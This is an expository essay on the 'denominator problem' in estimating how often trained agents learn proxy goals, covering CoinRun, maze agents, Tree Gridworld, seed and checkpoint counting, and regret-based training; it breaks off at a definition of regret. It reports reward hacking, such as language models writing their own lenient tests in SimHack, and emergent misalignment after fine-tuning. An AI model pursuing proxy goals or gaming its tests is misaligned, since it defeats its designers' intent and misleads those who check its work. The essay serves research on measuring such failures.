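# The denominator problem in counting intended and proxy goals among trained agents

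## What a base rate of proxy goals counts

A base rate of proxy goals is the share of trained agents that pursue something other than what their designers intended. A trained agent is a learned policy or model that acts in an environment or through tools, such as a small network that plays a video game or a language model that operates software. Researchers have built a fair number of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, but these examples don't show how common such agents are. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a plain-language account of work at the AI company DeepMind, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) invited others to investigate that question. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count before running any experiment. A share needs a denominator, the number of units in the population that the rate covers, and trained agents do not come in obvious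 units.

### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform game that has become a standard test case. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 such levels and became good at them. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies as well as before.

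The agent's training record could not have shown which goal it had learned. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to go right take the same path through every training level and collect the same 10 points, a perfect score. The reward was correct, since it was given only for reaching the coin, but no level ever made the two agents behave differently.

Getting the coin was the intended goal, the thing the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Going right was a proxy goal: a different goal that earned nearly the same reward in training. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, one in which the intended goal and a given proxy goal call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the idea formally. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that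 a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta)$ the same quantity under the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$. The level does not distinguish the goals when

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

in other words when every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training in such a level can never penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly.

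A handful of distinguishing levels in training may not be enough either. Suppose they make up a share α of the training levels, and a policy is acceptable if its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. In the original CoinRun training α was zero, and Langosco and colleagues found the behaviour rarer once they varied the coin's position in some training levels. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how often a real training procedure produces one, which is what a base rate would measure.

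Since training scores are no help, the evidence has to come from a probe, which is a test that puts the agent in situations that distinguish the goals and records which goal its behaviour serves. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), working with the company Aligned AI, trained their own agent in the original way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent, which supposedly had no interest in coins, got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a policy of random rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because most of the coins were on the way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) confirmed the point in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Anyone who counted each collected coin as a success for the intended goal would therefore have badly misjudged the agent.

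A distinguishing situation also separates only the goals it was built to separate. Moving the coin shows that the agent is not after the coin, but "go right" and "go to the end wall" still predict the same run. To separate these two goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Likewise, when an agent does well on a probe, the result rules out one proxy goal, but the agent may have others that nobody thought to test.

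### Two definitions of the numerator

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. The two 2022 papers that established the term define it differently, so which agents count as cases depends on the definition.

Langosco and colleagues say a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour is goal-directed. They define "goal-directed" by comparing how probable the agent's path τ is under two explanations. The path has probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ if it came from something pursuing one of many possible goals, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ if it came from a "device", a fixed set of reactions to observations. The behaviour is goal-directed if $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably walked to where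 the goal used to be was classed as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised a single route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they judge by watching what the agent does.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent was capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If it was not, they call the case a failure of capability. They provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if it would do the task well after a little tuning, through prompting or further training, compared with what learning the task from scratch would take.

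Suppose a CoinRun agent's network can detect a coin only when the coin is against the end wall. (Langosco and colleagues remark that an agent might not recognise the coin elsewhere.) When the coin is in the middle of the level, this agent runs right, avoids every enemy, and gets little reward. Under the first definition, that is goal misgeneralization, because the behaviour is goal-directed and the reward is low. Under the second, it depends on how hard it would be to teach the agent to see the coin there. If that took about as much training as starting over, the agent never had the capability and is not counted in the numerator, even though a video of its runs would look the same as a video of an agent that sees the coin and runs past it.

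Evidence on the extra condition is harder to find, but researchers have closely examined another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in or near the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in the agent's network that track where the cheese is. By changing a single value in one of those channels, they could often send the agent towards a spot they had chosen. So the network can locate the cheese and steer by that information, even in mazes where it heads for the corner instead. This is good evidence that the agent would satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition, though it isn't the tuning test they propose.

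The second definition is closer to what people usually mean by a wrong goal, since an agent that cannot perceive the right target has not really chosen a different one. It also takes more work to apply, because every case needs a further test. In practice, a count based only on agents' behavior uses the first definition.

Both definitions require specifying what the designers wanted, which experimenters sometimes stipulate. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and studying the agent can't determine which they wanted.

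### The rate, and who stays in it

The rate itself is a simple fraction:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{agents that pursue a proxy goal}}{\text{agents in the population}}.$$

An agent in the population can have one of four statuses. Its behaviour in a probe may serve the intended goal or a proxy goal. It may instead behave incompetently in the new situation, which is a capability failure and reveals no goal. If nobody has adequately probed the agent, its status is unknown and it counts as neither intended nor proxy. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast.

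In an invented population of 100 agents, 30 have the intended goal, 20 have a proxy goal, 10 are capability failures and 40 are unknown. The base rate of proxy goals is 20% if the denominator includes all 100 agents, 22% if it excludes the capability failures, 33% if it excludes the unknowns, and 40% if it excludes both.

Each of these denominators gives a correct percentage, but of a different group of agents. An estimate of how many trained agents will competently pursue the wrong goal should include capability failures, while a study of how goals generalize when competence survives should exclude them. Excluding untested agents is a bigger step because it assumes that they resemble the tested ones. Reporting a percentage without stating which agents were excluded is seriously misleading.

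Exclusions of this kind already occur on a small scale. Langosco and colleagues' 89% figure for the yellow gem (n = 102) excludes occasions when the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, which is sensible because those occasions could not show a preference. The figure is also a share of occasions, not of agents. In their CoinRun experiments, they measured capability failure on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the levels with the moved coin. Because these two frequencies have different denominators, one cannot add them up and treat the remainder as agents with the intended goal.

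An agent's group also depends on the probe. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, which is goal misgeneralization. Because the same agent can fall into two of the four groups, a census has to fix the probe before assigning agents to them.

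Some agents fit none of the groups well. Mini and colleagues studied an agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the old corner, and it reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Simple features of the maze, such as how far away the cheese was, helped predict its choice, and the researchers conclude that it pursues several goals depending on context. It counts as a proxy agent if one clear lapse is enough, but as an agent with the intended goal if the majority of its choices decides.

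Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, handle this more carefully than most. They took a simplified version of the yellow-line maze and scored each agent on competence and preference over 1,000 unseen levels. They measured competence by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. They measured preference by the share of episodes in which the agent picked up one object before the other. They treated 80% as a full preference, because an agent that heads straight for one object steps on the other by accident about a fifth of the time. Several agents stayed fully competent but showed no preference. With both scores for each agent, readers can choose their own thresholds for competence and preference, which they can't do with only a count of "proxy" agents.

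### What to divide by

People who track harm from AI systems have the same problem. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use. The count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Santoro gives self-driving cars as an example where the problem largely does not arise, because regulators know both the number of crashes and the miles driven, and so can compare crashes per million miles between companies and over time.

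Healthcare is Santoro's hardest case. One could divide the harms by model inferences (every output an AI system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it), by AI-assisted clinical decisions (where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds), or by patient encounters in which an AI system was active in any way. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of inferences, so the choice can change the rate greatly. In a made-up example, a hospital records 10 harms in a period with 1,000 such encounters, 5,000 assisted decisions and 200,000 inferences. The rate is 1% per encounter, 0.2% per decision and 0.005% per inference. Santoro adds that each choice implies a different theory of where responsibility lies.

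Proxy goals are in one respect harder to count than his examples. Anyone can see a crash, but an agent with a proxy goal behaves exactly like one with the intended goal until it meets a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior. The numerator therefore depends on deliberate testing as much as the denominator depends on how it is defined.

A base rate of proxy goals among trained agents could use any of several units. One is the training run, a single execution of a training procedure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek count runs, and each dot in their plots is the agent from one run. A run can also produce many checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's parameters saved at different moments, and any of them could be the agent that someone tests or ships. Another option is to count the environments in which training yields a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues propose something close to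 this, which is to estimate what fraction of the features that never varied in training cause goal misgeneralization when someone varies them. One could also count published cases, which are the easiest to collect, or deployed systems, which matter most to the people who use them. CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end, as Langosco, Shah and Armstrong and their colleagues each trained it, counts as one environment, three papers, at least three training runs, any number of checkpoints and no deployed systems.

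## Counting training runs and checkpoints

The training run is the easiest of these units to sample properly. A training procedure fixes the environment, the reward, the network design, and the learning algorithm with its settings. Runs then differ only in their random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of a run. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, the seed sets the network's starting weights and the levels on which the agent practises. Each seed yields one trained agent, so a list of seeds can serve as a sampling frame, a list of the whole population from which a researcher can draw cases at random.

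The base rate then has a precise meaning. If $\pi_s$ is the agent that the procedure produces from seed $s$, the rate is

$$p = \Pr_{s}\left[\pi_s \text{ pursues a proxy goal}\right].$$

If a researcher draws $n$ seeds at random and $k$ of the resulting agents have a proxy goal, the estimate of $p$, the share of seeds that produce such agents, is $k/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is a frequency, like the share of faulty bulbs from one production line, and anyone with the code can check it by drawing more seeds. The count includes dull results as well as striking ones because the researcher fixed the list of seeds before seeing any agent.

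One training run may not be enough, because runs may not all turn out alike. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still behave differently in new situations. Which one a run ends with depends partly on the learning method's built-in tendencies and partly on chance, such as the starting weights. Training is called underspecified when the data fit several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues documented this underspecification in 2020 for several kinds of machine-learning model. Retraining with a new seed left the ordinary test score unchanged but altered performance off-distribution (in situations unlike those met in training). Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the same effect in agents' goals.

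### A thousand maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with the original code for the yellow-line maze, which shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so an agent that seemed to prefer the gem may often not have seen the line. Their simplified game has a single small maze size, no dead ends, and objects redrawn in pure colours. It also cut the time for a run on a graphics processor (GPU) from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes, which made it practical to count runs. In all, they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes.

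The main experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, differing only in their random seed. All were tested on the same unseen levels, each with a yellow gem and a red line. Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. If the designers wanted an agent that reaches lines, most of the 100 runs produced a proxy goal.

The same 100 agents then had to choose between the yellow gem and a green line. Many preferred the line, although others still went for the gem, and most remained competent. When the line was blue, some agents lost their competence. Nobody retrained the agents between tests, yet the share of runs with a proxy goal fell when the line changed from red to green.

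The proposed explanation is that agents can rely on different colour channels. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, without blue, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through any of the three channels, and nothing in training favours one of them. An agent that relies on the green channel barely detects a red line, so it heads for the yellow gem. It detects a green line as strongly as the gem, and in that case it goes for the line. An agent that relies on the red channel barely detects the green line and passes it by.

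Some of their further experiments support this account. The background textures in the mazes are not evenly spread over the three colour channels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines gave such different results. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the two sets of results were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines also partly predicted whether it would take a yellow gem over a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

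That leaves much unexplained, and one result goes against the account. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the agents had only one channel to learn from. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the gem, and the researchers say they do not know why.

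If the channel account is even partly right, it also matters for the numerator. An agent that can hardly see a red line is like a CoinRun agent that cannot detect a coin in the middle of a level. Both are cases of goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but may not be under the one Shah and colleagues use.

The proxy rate for this training procedure depends on the test, because each test measures something different. In an invented example, 90 of 100 agents choose the gem over the red line and 40 choose it over the green line. The proxy rate is then 90% on the first test and 40% on the second. If an agent counts as a proxy agent when it chooses the gem in either test, the rate is between 90% and 100%. If it has to choose the gem in both, the rate is between 30% and 40%. Counting each training run as one unit settles the denominator, but anyone reporting the rate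 still has to state which tests they used and how they combined the results.

Studies of language models face the same difficulty. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, sometimes produces "emergent misalignment", in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that published rates of emergent misalignment depend on the small set of questions used, the choice of judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They also warn that the usual tests can count a loss of capability as misalignment. Their tests on eight models showed that similar overall rates could come from very different kinds of misbehaviour.

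### How many runs a rare goal takes

In the maze study's largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched for unusual agents. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 different pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour, which makes it a capability failure on that test.

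One case in 512 is a rate of about 0.2%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the top of the range is over 200 times the bottom. Even that interval overstates the precision, because the method assumes that someone chose the outcome before looking at the data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had 22 measurements for each agent and searched them with several outlier-detection tools, so they were almost certain to find some agent that was unique in some way. Agent-439 is good evidence that a seed alone can produce such an agent, but poor evidence of how often this happens. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to fix this one test in advance and run it on new seeds.

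The number of new seeds follows from a short calculation. If a proxy goal arises in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs has it is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-500 outcome,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1/500)} \approx 1{,}497.$$

About 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 GPU hours at 40 minutes each, or about 60,000 at the 40 hours that a run took in the original maze. By the same formula, the 512-run experiment has a 64% chance of containing at least one such agent, and a 100-run experiment has only an 18% chance.

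All this work may produce no more than one case, which is too few to estimate a rate. To estimate the rate to within half its value in either direction, a researcher needs about 16 cases, or about 8,000 runs if the rate is 1 in 500.

Common proxy goals take far fewer runs to study than rare ones. If 30 of 100 runs have one, the 95% interval is roughly 21% to 40%, which is precise enough to tell a procedure that often produces the goal from one that seldom does. When none of $n$ runs shows a proxy goal, the true rate may still be high if $n$ is small. The 95% upper limit on the rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 3% for 100 runs, 26% for ten and 63% for three.

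Discarding any runs spoils this arithmetic. In a grid game called Monster Gridworld, where the agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters, Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds for each condition, dropped the best and worst performers, and averaged the other eight. That is a reasonable way to steady an average, which is what they wanted to show. But an agent with a rare goal may well be the best or worst performer, so a count of proxy goals has to include every run.

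### Why checkpoints are a different unit

A single training run can save hundreds of checkpoints, but these are all copies of one agent at different points in training, so counting them separately does not give a larger sample of agents. The share of checkpoints with a proxy goal mostly measures how much of the run the agent spent pursuing one.

Another of Shah and colleagues' environments, Tree Gridworld, makes this plain. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that holds up to ten trees, and it earns one point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back, but more slowly when few are left. With $n$ trees standing, the probability that a new one appears is

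$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

That is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one tree, and one in a million with none. The agent therefore earns most in the long run if it chops less when trees are scarce. It learns continuously in an environment that never resets, so if it clears the grid, it has to wait for a tree to grow.

At the start, the agent moves at random and seldom chops anything. While it is this clumsy, chopping better always earns more reward, so the reward does not distinguish the intended goal of chopping sustainably from the proxy goal of chopping as fast as possible. When its reward peaks, the agent chops well enough to strip most of the 256 copies of the grid it is training on, and it then gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to spare the last few trees. By the end, it hardly seeks out trees when six or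 fewer are standing, chops readily when there are seven or more, and usually has between six and nine on the grid.

Shah and colleagues plot one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other seeds. The base rate of proxy goals here is about 0% if we count the agent at the end of each run, and about 100% if we count the runs that had the proxy goal at some point. Counting checkpoints gives a figure in between, which depends on when training stopped and when the software saved a copy. Suppose the destructive phase covers 20 of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. Extending the same run to twice its length, with no further change in the agent's behaviour, would lower the proxy share from 20% to 10%.

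Checkpoints are also often unevenly spaced. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a large collection of repeated language-model runs with 154 checkpoints each. Eleven of the 154 come before step 1,000 of a 143,000-step run, so the first 0.7% of training supplies 7% of the checkpoints. This spacing suits research on early learning, but in a plain count of checkpoints, any behaviour confined to that early period would look about ten times as common as in an evenly spaced sample.

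A researcher can avoid the problem by taking one checkpoint from each run under a fixed rule, which then becomes part of the procedure. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten seeds, they kept the parameters that had earned the highest average reward during each run. This keeps the run as the unit of counting, but choosing by reward does not rule out a proxy goal that earns the same reward as the intended one.

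The rule could instead be to test every run at the same step. Even then, runs of one procedure can be at different stages, as a study of reward hacking shows. Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flaw in the reward, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward is correct. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models to solve programming problems in settings with a deliberate loophole. In one setting, the model could earn full reward by writing its own lenient test. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

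One study ran each of eight training recipes with ten seeds, then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset of hacking in one group differed from the median in the other by 24% on average. Near the typical onset, some runs of a recipe will already show hacking while others will not, so a study that tests one run at one step may or may not find it.

Deng and colleagues treat the onset as a distribution over runs. A similar approach would suit proxy goals, with researchers probing every run at several fixed steps and reporting the share of runs that have the proxy goal at each step. In Tree Gridworld, that share would rise from near zero to near 100% and then fall again. Plotting it would show how many runs pick up the goal and how long they keep it, which no single percentage can show.

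### Models that developers train only once

The main objection to counting runs is that developers seldom repeat the ones that matter most. They usually train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek accept that experiments like theirs would be infeasible on such models. The rate $p$ is still well defined, since the developer could have used another seed, but one run provides very little information about it. The exact 95% interval for $p$ is 2.5% to 100% if that run produced a proxy goal, and 0% to 97.5% if it did not.

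A developer deciding whether to use a training procedure wants to know how often it goes wrong, which is $p$. Once the model exists, its users are dealing with one set of weights, however many copies are in service. They would learn more from a good probe of that model than from a statistic about other models the procedure could have produced. A run-based rate is therefore most useful before training. For a frontier model, it would have to come from smaller models or from the cheaper stages of training, and results so far conflict on whether such evidence carries over.

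The *PolyPythias* collection contains 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The researchers stopped there because of the computing cost. They mention one set of larger models, ten with 7 billion parameters each, whose checkpoints are not public.

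Van der Wal and colleagues found that seeds made little difference to overall accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except in two runs. Both were of 410-million-parameter models, the largest size, so the outliers are 4% of all runs and 20% of runs at that size. Both also had sudden spikes in training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. An engineer could have spotted these runs without a probe, unlike an agent that has quietly learned a proxy goal.

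Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models trained with different seeds answered the same questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only about 0.5, so models with nearly the same average score often got different questions right.

Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next word or word fragment in a text. The models' predictions grew more alike early in training, then diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, but the smaller ones never did. On this evidence, experiments with small models would exaggerate how much the seed matters in large ones.

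But models that agree on ordinary text may still have different goals, just as coin-seeking and right-going agents agree on CoinRun's training levels. Detecting proxy goals requires comparing the models off-distribution, where one recent experiment suggests that models that agree in training may disagree.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small models that differed only in their seeds on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

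The models' final pre-training losses were within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models (5.4%, 95% interval about 3% to 9%) reached 0.30. Picking the models with the lowest loss would hardly have helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among those 15. Accuracy on unmixed examples was also a poor predictor, because models that failed the mixed test had often learned the fine-tuning task as well as those that passed.

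This experiment shows that seeds can greatly affect off-distribution performance even when training scores barely reveal the difference. But the failure to carry over involved a skill, so the experiment does not show that goals vary in the same way. The models were also tiny, with six layers, and the text was artificial. Yang and Park found that Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters also differ by seed in how well they generalize after fine-tuning, but those are still far smaller than frontier models.

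In the same study, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pre-trained models with 14 different seeds each, producing 98 fine-tuned models. For models that had generalized clearly well or clearly badly, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pre-training seed. This result bears on whether to count the experiment as 98 runs or seven.

Researchers who study misbehaviour in language models usually repeat only the fine-tuning, because pre-training is too expensive. Their rate therefore covers only fine-tunings of one existing model. If the pre-training seed largely determines the outcome, as it did for most of these seven, nearly all the runs will agree, and the researchers may wrongly attribute the agreement to the fine-tuning data.

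The few direct studies of fine-tuned misbehaviour report modest differences between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two harmless general-purpose datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant for every combination of model and dataset, but the amount varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the same procedure gave a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A study that counted models scoring above 0.8 as unsafe would have included only one of those two runs. Fraser and colleagues report 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, which works out at 30 runs with a checkpoint saved after each of five passes through the data.

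In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), researchers repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules to look for a solution that fit the training data equally well but without the broad misbehaviour. They found no strong example. This counts against the idea that a lucky run would often escape the problem, although they varied the schedule and not just the seed, and such a search can easily miss a rare outcome. If an outcome occurs in one run in ten, for example, five runs have only a 41% chance of including it.

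Better estimates are feasible for small models. Deng and colleagues spent about 9,000 GPU hours on 325 runs with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, or about 28 hours a run. At that rate, the 1,497 runs needed to catch a 1-in-500 outcome would take about 41,000 GPU hours.

Most studies stop far short of this. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such fine-tuning experiments just once, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compares three seeds, likewise attributes the rarity of such comparisons to their cost. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also uses three seeds but reports the mean, which doesn't show how many of the runs produced a misaligned model. If 30% of answers are misaligned on average, all three models may misbehave 30% of the time, or one may do so 90% of the time and the others never.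 Reporting the three scores separately would distinguish these cases without any extra training.

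## Counting environments, and the case for conditional rates

A claim about trained agents in general has to cover many tasks, which is the argument for counting environments instead of runs. A thousand more runs in the yellow-line maze would give a precise estimate of how often one training procedure produces an agent that prefers gems, but almost no information about agents that drive forklifts or answer customers' emails. An environment here is a task plus the situations in which the agent practises it, including any features that happen to occur together in training, like the coin and the end wall in CoinRun.

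A short calculation shows how much the number of environments can matter. Let $p_e$ be the share of runs in environment $e$ that produce a proxy goal. A researcher picks $m$ environments at random, trains $n$ agents in each, and averages the results. The standard error of that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{w}{mn}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p_e$ between environments and $w$ is the average of $p_e(1-p_e)$, which reflects the variation between runs in the same environment. Extra runs per environment shrink only the second term. Suppose half of all environments produce proxy goals in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, so that the true average is 50%. A thousand runs in one environment leave a standard error of 40 percentage points, because the result will be close to either 90% or 10%. Spreading the same thousand runs over 50 environments, with 20 in each, brings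 the standard error down to about 6 points.

A single rate may not be enough, because there are reasons to doubt that the rate is much the same in every environment. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often, and tasks presumably differ in whether they contain such proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained the same kind of network with the same learning algorithm in three environments, and controlled how often training showed the agent that the proxy was wrong.

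### How often training separates the goals

In this formal setting, an environment is a collection of levels, and a goal is a reward function that applies across all of them. A level is "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the remaining levels do not distinguish the goals at all. The most worrying case is an α near zero and a β near one, since the agent then rarely encounters distinguishing levels in training but encounters them almost all the time in deployment.

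Their theorem about rare distinguishing levels also puts a figure on the damage. Write $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ for the mix of levels before and after deployment, and ε for the shortfall in average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, that training tolerates. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ for which

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon,$$

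$$V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}),$$

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

The policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and loses more than βC of the return the designers wanted.

The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. Its loss is zero in levels that do not distinguish the goals and at most 1, the full scale, in levels that do. Distinguishing levels make up only α of training, so the average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, the policy loses more than $C$ in a share β of levels. For example, with α = 0.02, ε = 0.05, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, its average loss is at most 0.02 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

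A proxy goal can survive training even when α is above ε, because the theorem assumes the worst case, in which following the proxy forfeits everything in a distinguishing level. If the proxy falls short by only 0.2 in such a level, its average shortfall in training is 0.2α, and a tolerance of 0.05 would allow it until α reached 25%. Small mistakes should therefore survive much more contrary evidence than large ones, and the α needed to prevent a proxy goal should vary from task to task.

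### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels. The proxy goal is to reach the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese ordinarily lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy goal is to collect keys. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so the mouse can use every key it collects. The levels that distinguish the two goals have ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that pursues the proxy goal wastes time collecting more keys than it can use.

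The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. For each combination of α and training method, they trained eight seeds in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests. They measured the agents' average return on 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels. They also checked that the agents still performed well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy where they failed at the intended goal, which helps to rule out a lack of capability as the cause of the failures.

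Standard training, known as domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mix. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents trained this way pursued the proxy until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, they were robust from an α of about 1%. The amount of contrary evidence needed differed about tenfold between environments that have very similar descriptions.

The difference may arise partly because some mistakes lose more reward than others, although the researchers do not test this. In Cheese on a Dish, taking the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses the cheese for good. A mouse that visits the empty corner can still find the cheese afterwards. Collecting surplus keys only delays opening the chests. In these experiments, each step of delay reduced the value of a later reward by 0.1%, so a 20-step detour reduced a chest's value by about 2%,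 provided that the episode did not end first.

The experiments use too few seeds to estimate a base rate precisely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot average returns across seeds, which suits their question about training methods but doesn't show how many runs ended with a proxy goal. Even if all eight Cheese in the Corner agents had the intended goal at some value of α, the 95% upper limit on the proxy rate would be 31%, and it would be higher with three or five agents. Calling an environment robust also requires a limit on how many runs can end with a proxy goal, such as none or fewer than half.

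The training method mattered as well. Regret is the gap between the best return available in a level and the return that the agent actually gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

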